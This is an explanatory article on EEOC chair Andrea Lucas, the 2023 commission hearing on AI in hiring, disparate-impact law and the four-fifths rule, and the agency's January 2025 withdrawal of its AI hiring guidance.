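# Andrea Lucas and the EEOC's withdrawal of its AI hiring guidance

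## Andrea Lucas, the EEOC and the law on hiring tests

Andrea Lucas is an American employment lawyer who chairs the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the five-seat federal agency that enforces most federal laws against job discrimination. Those laws apply equally to paper tests and to AI hiring tools, meaning software that scores, ranks, screens or matches job applicants, whether by machine learning or fixed rules. The EEOC decides which complaints to pursue, which lawsuits to file and what advice to publish. Lucas took charge in January 2025. That month the agency removed its documents on AI in hiring, and it has since stopped enforcing disparate impact law, which covers unintended harm from neutral-looking tests.

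Lucas has said little about AI. Her official biography, the EEOC's *Andrea R. Lucas, Chair*, lists selected speeches, statements and articles on corporate diversity programs, antisemitism, harassment, pregnancy and sex, but none of their titles mentions AI. Her views on hiring software must mostly be inferred from her general record on discrimination law.

After law school at the University of Virginia, Andrea Lucas clerked for the federal trial court in the Eastern District of Virginia. She then practiced in the Washington office of Gibson, Dunn & Crutcher, where she defended employers in discrimination suits, ran sexual harassment investigations and advised boards on compliance. President Trump nominated her to the EEOC in his first term, and she joined in October 2020. She stayed on as a Republican member through the Biden presidency, when Charlotte Burrows, a Democrat, was chair. Trump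 made Lucas Acting Chair on January 20, 2025. The Senate confirmed her to a further term on July 31, 2025, by 52 votes to 45, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Andrea Lucas confirmed as Chair of EEOC* (2025). That term runs to July 1, 2030. She was designated full Chair on November 5, 2025, according to her biography, and the EEOC announced it the next day in *Andrea R. Lucas Designated Chair of the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (2025).

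### What Lucas wants the agency to do

The first priority listed in the biography is "rooting out unlawful DEI-motivated race and sex discrimination" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). The others concern bias against American workers in favor of foreign ones, a "biological and binary" view of sex, and religious bias and harassment.

Lucas set out the legal argument behind the first priority in an interview in April 2024, when she was still in the minority. She argued that employers may not let race or sex motivate any employment decision, not even as a "plus factor or a tiebreaker", whichever group benefits. She granted that Supreme Court precedent leaves a narrow exception for voluntary affirmative action plans, but doubted that employers who set race- or sex-based workforce goals were meeting its conditions. The National Law Review's *EEOC Commissioner Andrea Lucas Discusses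 Workplace DEI* (2024) notes that she was speaking for herself, not the agency.

As chair, she has acted on this argument. In December 2025 she posted on X inviting white men who had experienced race or sex discrimination at work to contact the EEOC. In May 2026 the agency sued the New York Times Company on behalf of a white man, which she called the first such suit in ten years. That month she told a Federalist Society panel that earlier Republican leaders of the agency had either acted like Democrats or ignored the agency. She said the Trump administration had found "a third way", which was to "effectively and aggressively enforce the law" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Chair Calls Some Ex-GOP Leaders 'Weaker' Democrats*, 2026).

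Critics think the agency has narrowed its work to causes the administration favors. Lucas replied at a Fortune conference, also in May 2026, that the agency has "a broader mandate" and works for people of every race and both sexes. As evidence, HR Dive (2026) reported, she cited the $528 million the agency had recovered the year before through mediation, conciliation and settlements. This is weak evidence because the total doesn't indicate whether the agency has dropped some kinds of case while adding others, and dropping a kind of case is what matters for AI hiring tools.

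### How the commission works

Most of the EEOC's cases begin with a charge, a formal complaint of discrimination. A worker or applicant normally has to file one before suing under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans job discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Agency staff investigate the charge and can subpoena the employer's records. If they find reasonable cause to believe the employer broke the law, the agency tries to reach a settlement, a stage called conciliation. If that fails, the agency may sue.

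The agency sues in its own name. It can seek relief for a whole group without meeting the rules for a private class action, as the EEOC explains in a guide to its litigation work. Both the subpoena and the group claim are useful in cases about hiring software, because a rejected applicant knows only about one rejection, while an investigator can ask for the results of everyone who went through the same screen.

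The EEOC is the only federal agency that can investigate and sue private employers under the job discrimination laws. Under Title VII, it can sue those with at least 15 employees, according to the EEOC. For state and local governments, the EEOC investigates and the Justice Department decides whether to sue. Littler (2026), a law firm that represents employers, counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, close to the previous year's total and part of a downward trend. Because the agency files so few suits, much of its influence on employers comes from what it publishes and what it is willing to investigate.

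The chair can do some of this alone. Title VII makes the chair responsible for the agency's "administrative operations", which Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes as hiring and evaluating senior executives, including the 15 district directors who run the field offices, and moving money between programs. Other actions need a vote of the commission. Faegre Drinker's *EEOC Quorum Restored* (2025) lists adopting or rescinding formal guidance, authorizing litigation, approving briefs in other people's cases and changing the agency's strategic enforcement plan. A vote is valid only if at least three commissioners are in office.

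For most of 2025 the EEOC had only two commissioners. On January 27, a week after making Lucas Acting Chair, Trump fired Burrows, whose term ran to July 2028, and Jocelyn Samuels, another Democrat, whose term ran to July 2026. Paretti (2025) reported in *Trump Fires EEOC Commissioners, General Counsel, Depriving Agency of Quorum* that he also fired the general counsel, Karla Gilbride. No president had removed an EEOC commissioner before. Lucas and one Democrat, Kalpana Kotagal, remained. Without a quorum, they could not adopt rules or guidance, but the chair kept her administrative powers, so Lucas could still direct the staff.

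The quorum returned with Brittany Panuccio, a Republican and former federal prosecutor. The Senate confirmed her on October 7, 2025, by 51 votes to 47, and she took the oath on October 27, exactly nine months after the firings. The new majority soon used its votes to give itself and the chair more control:

- On January 14, 2026, it gave the chair sole authority to set the agenda and dates of public meetings and to decide which matters go to a vote without one. Lucas defended the change by saying that "elections have consequences", according to JD Supra's *EEOC Consolidates Power, Signaling Aggressive, ‘America First’ Agenda Enforcement* (2026).
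- On January 22 it took back the power to approve almost all lawsuits, much of which the commission had delegated to its general counsel some thirty years earlier. Lucas argued, in a statement published by the EEOC (2026), that Congress had given this power to the commissioners and that a vote brings "transparency and accountability".

Both votes were 2–1. A lawsuit over an AI hiring tool now needs approval from a majority of the commissioners, so Lucas and Panuccio can block one even if the field office and the general counsel want to file it.

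Samuels sued over her dismissal, but her case ended without a ruling. In mid-2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove the leaders of independent agencies without cause, and HR Dive reported that Samuels then dropped the suit, seeing no "viable path forward". Her claim had also been difficult from the start because Title VII gives commissioners fixed terms but does not expressly limit the president's power to remove them.

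The commission still needs every sitting member for a quorum. In November 2026 Trump nominated Matt Zandi, a Justice Department official, to Samuels's old seat. Olson (2026), in *Trump nominates Justice Department official to an EEOC seat*, reported that the fifth seat had no nominee. Zandi would be the third Republican, the most that Title VII allows from one party. Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027, and leading Democratic senators have vowed not to confirm any of Trump's nominees to the agency. Kotagal's term ends in 2027. Commissioners may stay on for a limited time after their terms expire, but if Kotagal leaves before the Senate confirms anyone, the commission will be back to two members and unable to vote.

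### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII applies to hiring tests in two ways. The first, disparate treatment, means intentionally treating a person differently because of a protected trait. A recruiter who throws out applications from women commits it, and so does a company that sets its software to do the same. The trait need not be the only reason, because section 703(m) requires only that race or sex was "a motivating factor". This provision is the textual basis for Lucas's position on tiebreakers.

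Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice that the employer cannot justify harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended the harm. This concept fits most worries about AI hiring tools better, because a model that doesn't use race or sex can still reject one group far more often than another.

The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. The electricity company Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs it had previously given only to white workers. Black applicants, whom segregated schools had taught badly, failed these requirements at a much higher rate. The lower court had found no intention to discriminate. The justices did not overturn that finding, but they ruled unanimously for the Black employees because the company had never shown that the requirements were related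 to the work. A vice president testified that the company expected them to improve the workforce generally, but employees without a diploma or a test score were already doing the same jobs well. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote in the opinion that a test must "measure the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract" (abridged in Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, 1971).

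An employer that buys a scoring tool today because it sounds likely to find better people, and never checks the scores against job performance, is in much the same position as Duke Power. But Burger also wrote in the opinion that Title VII guarantees nobody a job, that tests are useful, and that Congress had banned preference for "any group, minority or majority". Lucas could quote that last line to support her own priorities.

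In *Griggs*, the court based the disparate-impact doctrine on its reading of Title VII. Congress then wrote the doctrine into the statute with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which added section 703(k). The EEOC can therefore stop bringing disparate-impact cases, but it cannot repeal the rule. Section 703(k), which the EEOC publishes in *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, sets out a three-step test.

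1. The person complaining must single out a particular employment practice and show that it has a disparate impact on a group that Title VII protects. Pointing at an unbalanced workforce is not enough. If the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the complainant may treat the whole process as one practice, which could help against a model that folds hundreds of inputs into a single score.
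2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The burden of proof is the employer's here. If it fails, it loses.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that an alternative practice would serve the employer's purpose with less discriminatory effect, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

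Business necessity is a defense only to disparate impact. An employer that discriminates on purpose cannot plead it.

### The four-fifths rule

Section 703(k) sets no threshold for how large a disparity has to be. As a first check, employers and investigators have long used the four-fifths rule, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate and flags any ratio below 80%. This rule of thumb appears in the Uniform Guidelines, the 1978 federal guidelines on testing whether a hiring procedure has a disparate impact and is valid for the job. The guidelines are themselves now under attack from within the federal government.

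Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and a résumé-scoring tool passes 60 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.30, and the ratio is

$$\frac{0.30}{0.60} = 0.5,$$

well below 0.8. For the tool to clear the line, at least 48 women would have had to pass.

A ratio of 0.5 is a warning sign, not proof of a violation, partly because the ratio ignores the number of applicants. If three of five men and two of five women pass, the ratio is 0.67 and the rule flags the tool, even though one more woman passing would have made the rates equal. The rule can also miss a real difference. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and pass rates of 50% and 41%, the ratio is 0.82 and the rule flags nothing, although a gap of 900 people is very unlikely to be due to chance.

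The other reason is that the ratio bears only on the first of the three steps. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap. Suppose the complainant traces it to the points that the tool deducts for breaks in employment. The employer may still prove that unbroken employment predicts good work in that job, and then the tool is lawful unless there is a better alternative, such as a short skills test that predicts performance equally well and passes men and women at closer rates. If the complainant shows that such an alternative exists and the employer won't switch, the employer loses.

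Section 703(l), also added by the 1991 act, bans employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs on the basis of race or sex. Lowering the pass mark for women until 48 of them passed would satisfy the four-fifths rule but violate Title VII. The employer therefore has to change the test for everybody, for instance by no longer deducting points for career breaks from any applicant's score.

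## What Lucas and Burrows said about AI at the EEOC, 2021 to 2024

The EEOC held a public hearing on big data in employment in 2016. In October 2021 Charlotte Burrows, who had become chair that January, started a standing program called the AI and Algorithmic Fairness Initiative. One of its stated goals, according to JD Supra, was to issue guidance on "algorithmic fairness and the use of AI in employment decisions". The agency held listening sessions with interested groups and trained its staff. It also published technical assistance, which explains existing law to the public and creates no new legal duty, on disability law in May 2022 and on Title VII in May 2023.

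### The January 2023 hearing

Between those two documents, on January 31, 2023, the commission heard twelve witnesses on AI in employment over almost four hours. The hearing is the fullest known record of Lucas's views on the subject. Four commissioners were in office: Burrows, Jocelyn Samuels, Lucas and the other Republican, Keith Sonderling. Each made a short statement and had ten minutes to question each of the three panels. The machine-generated transcript, the EEOC's *Navigating Employment Discrimination in AI and Automated Systems* (2023), garbles some passages, but Lucas's remarks can be identified because Burrows calls on her by name before each of her turns.

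Burrows opened the hearing by saying that the civil rights laws contain no exception for new technology. She wanted it to inform public debate and the agency to do its part, from educating employers, vendors, unions and workers to bringing enforcement actions.

Lucas accepted most of this. She said everyone in the debate recognized "the potential for intentional and unintentional discrimination" as employers came to depend on AI. She thought Title VII and similar laws already offered "robust protections", provided the agency used them fully and took "a fresh look at underused provisions". But she asked how the agency could help employers comply "without us overreaching or over regulating". She also asked how to guard against "discriminatory impacts and outcomes", which is close to the language of disparate impact, and she did not object to that doctrine during the hearing.

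Lucas's one complaint was about the witnesses. Sonderling had just said that the agency needed to hear from the people who made hiring products to learn how they worked. Lucas agreed, and added that if vendors contribute to the problem, as some argue, the agency has to deal with them directly to solve it. The official witness list, the EEOC's *Meeting of January 31, 2023* (2023), supports her complaint. It includes academics, advocates, lawyers and an official of the US Chamber of Commerce, but no AI vendor and no employer that uses the tools.

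Sonderling went too far, though, in saying that no witness had ever designed, built, sold or bought workplace AI. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Samuels that he had worked with a vendor. In his experience, vendors test only for what they think the EEOC's guidelines require, because the results of any further test could be used against them later.

### Whether Title VII reaches AI vendors

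Lucas spent her first ten minutes questioning Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, mostly about vendors. Title VII covers only employers, employment agencies, unions and training programs. A rejected applicant can sue the employer that used a biased tool, but the company that built the tool is not the applicant's would-be employer, even if it screens applicants for thousands of firms. Lucas said she was "very interested in the scope of textual liability for non-employer entities", meaning liability based on the words of the statute.

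Lucas started from an idea in a 2017 article by Kim. Title VII forbids employers to "limit, segregate, or classify" applicants in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of race or sex. Kim thought these words might fit sorting software better than the case law on disparate impact does, because judges developed that law with human decision-makers in mind. Lucas pointed out that the sections on employment agencies also prohibit discriminatory classification. This is probably the kind of "underused" provision she meant in her opening statement.

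Title VII defines an employment agency as anyone who regularly undertakes "to procure employees for an employer" or to procure job opportunities for workers, whether or not for pay. Lucas cited EEOC guidance from 1990 and 1991, under which the question is whether such procurement is an organization's principal function or a major activity. Kim's answer depended on the business:

- Job-matching platforms fit the definition fairly comfortably, because matching is what they are for.
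- Advertising platforms such as Facebook and Google are a closer question, because job ads are a small part of what they carry.
- An AI vendor could qualify. Kim expected that some would, depending on what the vendor builds, how it markets the product and how employers use it.

Kim also raised section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from liability for much of what other people post. Lucas replied that a platform would clearly be liable for discriminating as an employer, and she seemed to think that section 230 should not automatically protect it when it acts as an employment agency. Kim agreed. Lucas was pushing toward wider liability for technology companies here, despite her warning about over-regulation.

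Lucas then turned to a second theory of liability, third-party interference, which comes from *Sibley Memorial Hospital v. Wilson*, a 1973 federal appeals court decision. A male nurse said that a hospital had kept him from female patients who wanted to hire him. The hospital was not his employer and never would have been, but the court held that it could be liable under Title VII because it controlled his access to the work. Lucas thought the rule could be argued for from Title VII's text as well as its purpose, since the law protects any "individual" and not only an employee.

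Kim was more cautious about the interference theory because the cases she knew involved intentional discrimination. She thought the theory would cover a vendor that built a tool to discriminate but might not cover one whose tool discriminated by accident, though it might if an audit exposed the discriminatory effect and the tool stayed in use anyway.

That answer could lead an employer or vendor to conclude that it is safer not to run a disparate-impact analysis. Lucas raised this problem immediately, saying that some of her clients in private practice had hesitated to run one because they feared that knowing the result would leave them worse off. Venkatasubramanian had described the same fear among vendors half an hour earlier.

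### Demographic data inside the model

Kim had asked the EEOC to say clearly that correcting a model's disparate impact is not itself disparate treatment. Removing race and sex from the inputs doesn't solve the problem, because other inputs can act as proxies for them, and developers cannot find those proxies without demographic data. In her view, using the data while building a model is lawful if no decision about an individual worker depends on a protected trait.

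Lucas was unsure about the practice. She compared it with a large layoff, in which managers first choose whom to dismiss and somebody else then checks the choices by race, sex and age. She cared about the "very bright line between the decision maker and the auditor". If developers build demographics into the algorithm, the algorithm both decides and audits, and she asked how anyone could then remove the information about who belongs to which group.

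Kim called this a difficult gray area. Many uses of the data seemed safe to her, such as checking whether the training data represents all groups, whether errors fall mostly on one group, or whether the definition of a good employee is skewed. She found using protected traits to develop the predictions harder to defend, and suggested asking the technical witnesses about it.

Lucas did not raise it with them again, but Manish Raghavan of MIT answered part of it on the next panel. He said developers typically use demographic data to test a model before release and to find proxies they can remove, and that the finished model is not given an applicant's race or sex. He added that models with nearly equal accuracy often differ widely in whom they select. One might be 90% accurate with a large gap between groups, and another 89.5% accurate with a much smaller gap. A developer who looks only at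 accuracy will pick the first model and not notice that the other has a smaller gap.

This addresses Lucas's concern when individual applicants are scored, because the scoring software doesn't take group membership into account. It doesn't fully address her concern at the earlier step, when a developer prefers the second model because of its effect on groups. But her layoff example has the same weakness. If an auditor sends back a list of dismissals because it falls too heavily on one group, demographics have also influenced that result.

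The disagreement matters because Lucas has since argued, in an April 2024 interview reported by the National Law Review, that race and sex may not be used even as a tiebreaker. She was talking about diversity programs, not software, but a strict version of that rule could bar an employer from choosing the second of Raghavan's two models for its smaller gap. Yet under the third step of the disparate-impact test, an employer can be liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative. Lucas did not say at the hearing how she would reconcile the two rules.

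### Lucas's questions on age, diversity and existing guidelines

Lucas spent much of her time with the second panel on age discrimination. She told Adam Klein, a lawyer who represents workers, that she too was very concerned about it and about weak enforcement. She suggested that the risk of it in layoffs is sometimes highest when an employer puts racial and gender diversity ahead of age diversity, and asked whether AI could make this worse. Klein agreed that it was a serious concern, but said he had not seen an employer use AI to choose whom to dismiss. Gary Friedman, who represents employers, said he had seen very little of this.

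Lucas also asked Friedman whether companies were using AI for voluntary diversity programs by "putting a thumb on the scale", for example through a demographic preference in the algorithm. He said he was beginning to see it, but his examples were recruiting across a wider area and from a wider range of colleges. Neither involves a preference by race or sex, so his answer is poor evidence that employers were doing what Lucas feared.

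Lucas was skeptical of new paperwork. Klein wanted employers to tell applicants when they were using software to evaluate them, and Lucas asked what notice an ordinary person could understand and use. He replied that unions and civil rights groups could interpret the notices even if most applicants could not. She noted that employers who ask older workers to sign away age claims in a group layoff must already disclose the selection criteria, which would include any use of AI.

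On the last panel Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, described an audit of a hiring system in which the two traits most predictive of success were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. Ajunwa wanted the EEOC to announce that the Uniform Guidelines apply to such systems. Lucas thought they already applied, citing official questions and answers from 1979 under which the guidelines cover every selection procedure, not only written tests. She asked whether employers needed more education, and Ajunwa said yes. Lucas thought the same ignorance extended well beyond AI, for instance to employers who require a college degree.

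### Burrows on the four-fifths rule and enforcement

Burrows and Lucas both wanted to apply existing law to AI and to explain it better. Burrows thought that developers had misunderstood the four-fifths rule. She called it "a general rule of thumb not an absolute legal standard", but said employers and vendors were treating it as the whole test. She asked every witness on the first panel how to correct this. Kim confirmed that courts don't use the rule to decide liability. Venkatasubramanian recommended using several measures together, because engineers will aim at a single number if they are given one to meet.

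Raghavan partly defended the rule because it pushes developers to look for models with smaller gaps between groups, which they can often find with little loss of accuracy. The rule's weakness is that a tool can pass equal shares of men and women while predicting job performance well for men and badly for women. Burrows questioned him closely about this problem, called differential validity, which often arises when most of the training data comes from one group.

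Burrows's other questions also concerned people whom a tool might wrongly shut out. She asked how applicants with disabilities could request an accommodation in a fully automated process, and whether outside auditors would go easy on the companies paying them. Lucas focused more on the burdens of regulation and the possibility that employers would use AI to favor some groups. But Burrows also asked whether government audits might steer innovation too much, and Lucas showed at least as much interest as Burrows in making vendors liable.

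Burrows ended the hearing by promising to combat algorithmic discrimination "where we find it". She continued to campaign publicly, including at an October 2023 event at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, recorded in its *AI in Employment and Hiring* (2023). In April 2024 the EEOC and other federal agencies, including the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, issued a joint statement that existing laws apply to automated systems. Their statement expanded a similar one that four agencies had made a year before. The commission's published votes for April 2024 include none on the statement, so the statement is better evidence of Burrows's position than of Lucas's.

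### Lucas's votes on AI in 2023 and 2024

Outside the hearing, Lucas seems to have said very little about AI between 2020 and 2024. The National Law Review introduced her in 2024 as a frequent speaker on diversity programs, religion, pregnancy and disability, and did not mention AI. Sonderling was the Republican who spoke about it regularly. At the hearing he suggested that the EEOC might certify AI products, much as the Department of Agriculture certifies organic food. Lucas did not endorse this, and his many other statements on AI are not evidence of her views.

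Two of Lucas's votes are relevant to AI. On September 18, 2023, the commission adopted a five-year enforcement plan by 3–2, with Lucas and Sonderling voting against it (EEOC, *Commission Votes*, 2023). Vinopal (2023) reported in *Legislative lowdown* that employers' use of AI and machine learning was one of the plan's targets. But the plan set priorities for all of the agency's work, and the record gives no reasons for the votes, so Lucas may have opposed it for something unrelated to AI.

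The second vote is more informative because it concerned a single case about hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, had applied for more than a hundred jobs since 2017 at companies that screened applicants through Workday, a maker of human resources software. He alleged that he was rejected every time, once within 55 minutes, and that Workday's tools discriminated by race, age and disability. A judge dismissed his first complaint but let him amend it. When Workday moved to dismiss again, the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley. It was apparently the agency's first such brief on AI bias, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Case Tests EEOC Definition of Employment Agency*.

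The agency took no position on whether Mobley's allegations were true. In the EEOC's *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024), its lawyers argued that, if they were, Workday could be liable in three ways:

1. As an employment agency, because it allegedly assessed applicants, judged who was suitable and passed those people on to employers. Workday answered that Microsoft does not become a tax preparer when somebody does their taxes in Excel. The EEOC replied that Excel makes no decisions about anyone's taxes, whereas Workday's software allegedly rejected people.
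2. As an indirect employer, under the *Sibley* rule. Workday said that it had no control over its customers, who could stop using its tools at any time. The EEOC pointed out that the hospital had no control over its patients either. What counted was control over the applicant's access to the job.
3. As an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly delegated some hiring decisions to it.

Lucas had raised the first two theories with Kim fourteen months earlier. The EEOC's lawyers relied on the same 1990 and 1991 guidance and cited Kim's articles. But Lucas and Sonderling voted against the brief when the commission approved it on April 9, 2024, again by 3–2, according to the EEOC's *Commission Votes* (2024).

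Lucas did not automatically oppose Democratic proposals. Seyfarth Shaw counted 28 votes in fiscal 2023 in which she approved a matter that a fellow Republican opposed, eight of them on briefs in other people's cases. So she probably had a particular objection to the Workday brief, but her reasons are again not in the record. She may have decided after the hearing that the theories were wrong. She may equally have accepted that some vendors are employment agencies but agreed with Workday that screening people who have already applied is not "procuring" them. Or she may have thought it was too early in the case for the agency to take a side.

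## The removal of the EEOC's AI documents in January 2025

The EEOC took down its AI pages a week after Lucas became Acting Chair, during a wider change in federal AI policy. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, had directed agencies to address the safety, privacy and discrimination risks of AI. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. On January 23 he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which told agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of American "AI dominance". He also asked his advisers for an AI action plan within 180 days, according to K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025).

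The EEOC took down its AI pages on or about Monday, January 27, the day Trump fired Burrows and Samuels. That evening, Cullen (2025) reported in *EEOC Scrubs Info On LGBTQ Bias, AI, Diversity From Website* that the agency had also removed material on LGBTQ workers. According to the law firm Foley (2025), such material made up most of the agency's removals that month. Seyfarth Shaw later wrote that the AI documents were removed after Executive Order 14281, the April 2025 order against disparate-impact enforcement. The January news reports show that the documents were already gone by then, so the order cannot have been the reason.

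### The reason the agency gave

The EEOC said it had removed the documents because Trump had rescinded Biden's orders on AI, and that it wanted to make sure the documents were consistent with Trump's own order. A spokesperson said the agency was reviewing them, according to TechTarget's *Trump actions could undermine EEOC AI bias efforts*.

This explanation is only partly convincing. Trump's instruction to review actions taken under Biden's October 2023 order did not obviously cover the EEOC's two main documents, which date from May 2022 and May 2023. The agency was free to check them against the new policy anyway, but that looks more like a choice than a requirement. The Labor Department had made a similar choice the week before, when it withdrew its own guide to AI for developers and employers.

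Lucas seems never to have explained the removal in her own words. By contrast, on January 28 she issued a statement listing the gender identity material she had removed and explaining why. Her written testimony for her Senate confirmation hearing on June 18, 2025, published as *Statement of Andrea R. Lucas*, covers her father's experience of discrimination, her admiration for Justice Clarence Thomas and her opposition to "identity politics", but does not mention AI. At the hearing, Democrats repeatedly asked whether the agency was independent of the president, according to Bloomberg Government's *Democrats Question EEOC Acting Chair on Trump’s Agency Influence* (2025).

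It isn't known whether Lucas disagreed with anything in the documents. In 2023 she asked a witness whether employers needed more education about the existing rules, and education was the documents' main purpose.

### What the EEOC took down

Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* and the National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) between them list the missing material:

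- the home page of the 2021 AI and Algorithmic Fairness Initiative, with its records of listening sessions and joint statements with other agencies
- the May 2022 document on disability law and a tip sheet for workers
- the May 2023 document on Title VII
- a December 2024 fact sheet on wearable devices, in which the agency warned that tracking workers' heart rate, fatigue or brain activity could violate disability law.

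One page on AI and disability was still online in March 2026, but it contained little besides broken links and a video. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the ACLU of Massachusetts host copies of the two main documents.

### The 2022 document on disability

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) prohibits employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating against disabled people. *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software*, which the EEOC published in 2022, described three ways an employer could violate the ADA by using hiring software.

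One way an employer can violate the ADA is to refuse a reasonable accommodation, meaning a change in the usual procedure that lets a disabled person compete fairly. If an applicant with limited use of their hands has to take a timed knowledge test on a keyboard, the result will partly reflect how fast they type. The employer must therefore offer an accessible version, such as one with spoken answers, unless this would involve significant difficulty or expense. The applicant only has to say that a medical condition makes the test difficult, without mentioning the ADA or using the word "accommodation".

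An employer can also break the law by screening out a disabled person who could do the job. A chatbot that rejects everyone with a long gap in employment will reject someone who stopped working to get medical treatment. Video software that rates problem-solving from speech patterns will probably misjudge an applicant with a speech impediment. A personality test might correctly predict that someone with post-traumatic stress disorder would be distracted in an ordinary office, but that person might do well with noise-cancelling headphones, which the employer may be required to allow.

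The usual checks for bias don't catch these cases. When a vendor calls its tool "bias-free", it has typically compared average results by race or sex. The EEOC explained that this cannot rule out disability bias, because each disability is different and one person may do badly even if other disabled people do well. Even a validated test, one shown to measure something important for the job, can give the wrong result for an individual. A blind applicant with an excellent memory may still fail a memory test presented as a video game.

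The third kind of violation is asking about disability or health before making a conditional job offer. The EEOC did not think that every health-related question was prohibited. For example, a personality test may ask whether friends consider the applicant optimistic. But if someone with major depression loses the job because of the answer, the employer may have unlawfully screened that person out.

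Employers could not avoid these duties by hiring a vendor. If an applicant told the vendor about a problem and the vendor did nothing, the employer would probably be responsible even if it never heard about the problem. The EEOC advised employers to ask vendors whether the traits their tools measured were correlated with disabilities, and to tell applicants beforehand what a tool measured and how. It advised applicants who had already received a poor score to ask for a reassessment. The EEOC's tip sheet (2022) gave workers a shorter version of this advice.

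### The 2023 document on Title VII

The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023) was narrower. It covered how to tell whether a tool has a disparate impact, but not how an employer might justify one, and it did not address intentional discrimination. The agency started from the position that the Uniform Guidelines apply to any software that employers use to make or inform decisions about hiring, promotion or dismissal. Lucas had said much the same at the hearing less than four months earlier.

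The agency then repeated Burrows's warning about the four-fifths rule. It suggested that employers ask vendors whether they had relied on the rule or on a test of statistical significance, which courts often use. An employer that relied on a vendor's assurances about its tool could still be liable if they were wrong. The EEOC did not address whether the vendor itself could be liable under Title VII, the question that had most interested Lucas at the hearing.

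The passage on what to do about a disparate impact was probably the most useful to employers. The EEOC wrote that an employer who finds one while developing a tool can generally change the tool or choose another. It added that development can produce several comparably effective algorithms, and that an employer who considers a less discriminatory one but fails to adopt it may be liable. This was close to the assurance Pauline Kim had asked for at the hearing, and it fits Manish Raghavan's example of two models with nearly equal accuracy. But the agency did not explain how far developers may use data on race and sex to make a tool less discriminatory, the question that had worried Lucas.

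### Why the chair didn't need a vote

Both documents carry a note that the EEOC issued them "upon approval of the Chair", who was then Burrows. Commissioners do not vote on technical assistance, as Littler pointed out when the 2023 document appeared, so Burrows could publish both without persuading a Republican commissioner. For the same reason, Lucas could take them down alone, even though the EEOC lost its quorum that day.

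Lucas accepted that she could not remove documents the commission had adopted by vote. Paretti reported in *EEOC Acting Chair Issues Statement on Gender Identity* that her January 28 statement named three of them: the 2024 guidance on harassment, the agency's strategic plan and its Strategic Enforcement Plan. Lucas said she still opposed all three.

### What stayed in force, and the new enforcement plan

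The removal did not change employers' legal duties, which come from the statutes, not from technical assistance. Kim told TechTarget that she still thought the removal was significant as part of a broader turn away from enforcing civil rights and scrutinizing the technology industry.

The Strategic Enforcement Plan, which Lucas had voted against in September 2023, also remained in place for a while. It committed the agency to examining how employers used AI in job advertising, recruiting and hiring. Lucas may have voted against the plan over gender identity, since she listed it in her January 2025 statement among the documents she opposed on that issue.

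On June 4, 2026, Lucas signed the plan's replacement, the EEOC's *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), which does not mention AI. Brooks, DeGroff and Scroggins (2026) report that Lucas and Brittany Panuccio supported it and Kalpana Kotagal voted against it. They also note that older workers are no longer on the agency's list of vulnerable groups, although Lucas had told the 2023 hearing that she was very concerned about age discrimination. The EEOC can still pursue a case about hiring software, since the plan explicitly allows cases outside its priorities, but its staff no longer have an instruction to look for such cases.

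The new plan may also make some employers more nervous about fixing a biased tool. The commission lists "candidate evaluation methods that consider protected characteristics" among the practices that could be unlawful. The phrase refers to diversity programs, and the commission may not have been thinking of software. But an employer that chooses between two models partly because of their effects on women or Black applicants could reasonably wonder whether the phrase covers that choice, and the 2023 document would have offered some reassurance.

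As of December 2026, the federal government does not seem to have issued new guidance on AI in hiring, and the EEOC does not seem to have announced any result of its review. A general fact sheet on employment tests was still on the EEOC's website in March 2026. In August the commission adopted a separate strategic plan for 2026–2030, again by 2–1. Jackson Lewis' *EEOC's Updated Strategic Plan for 2026-2030* expects the agency to offer employers more compliance resources in line with its stated priorities. New material on AI is unlikely given those priorities.

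### Reactions to the removal

Employers' lawyers mostly told their clients to carry on as before. Cullen (2025) reported in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* that David Walton of Fisher Phillips said Title VII had always prohibited biased tools and neither president's order changed this. Adam Forman of Epstein Becker Green suggested that employers keep using the withdrawn documents as a guide to the law. Husch Blackwell continued to recommend internal audits and close attention to vendor contracts, and Jackson Lewis (2025) told companies that they still had legal responsibilities when using AI. These firms sell compliance advice, so their position is unsurprising, but they are right about the statutes.

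Joseph Lockinger of Cooley thought government agencies would be less likely to open investigations on their own, though workers could still sue. Rachel See of Seyfarth Shaw said the EEOC's AI documents had "got the issue on people's radars", according to Seyfarth's *Rachel See Discusses EEOC Changing AI Policies in Bloomberg Law* (2025).

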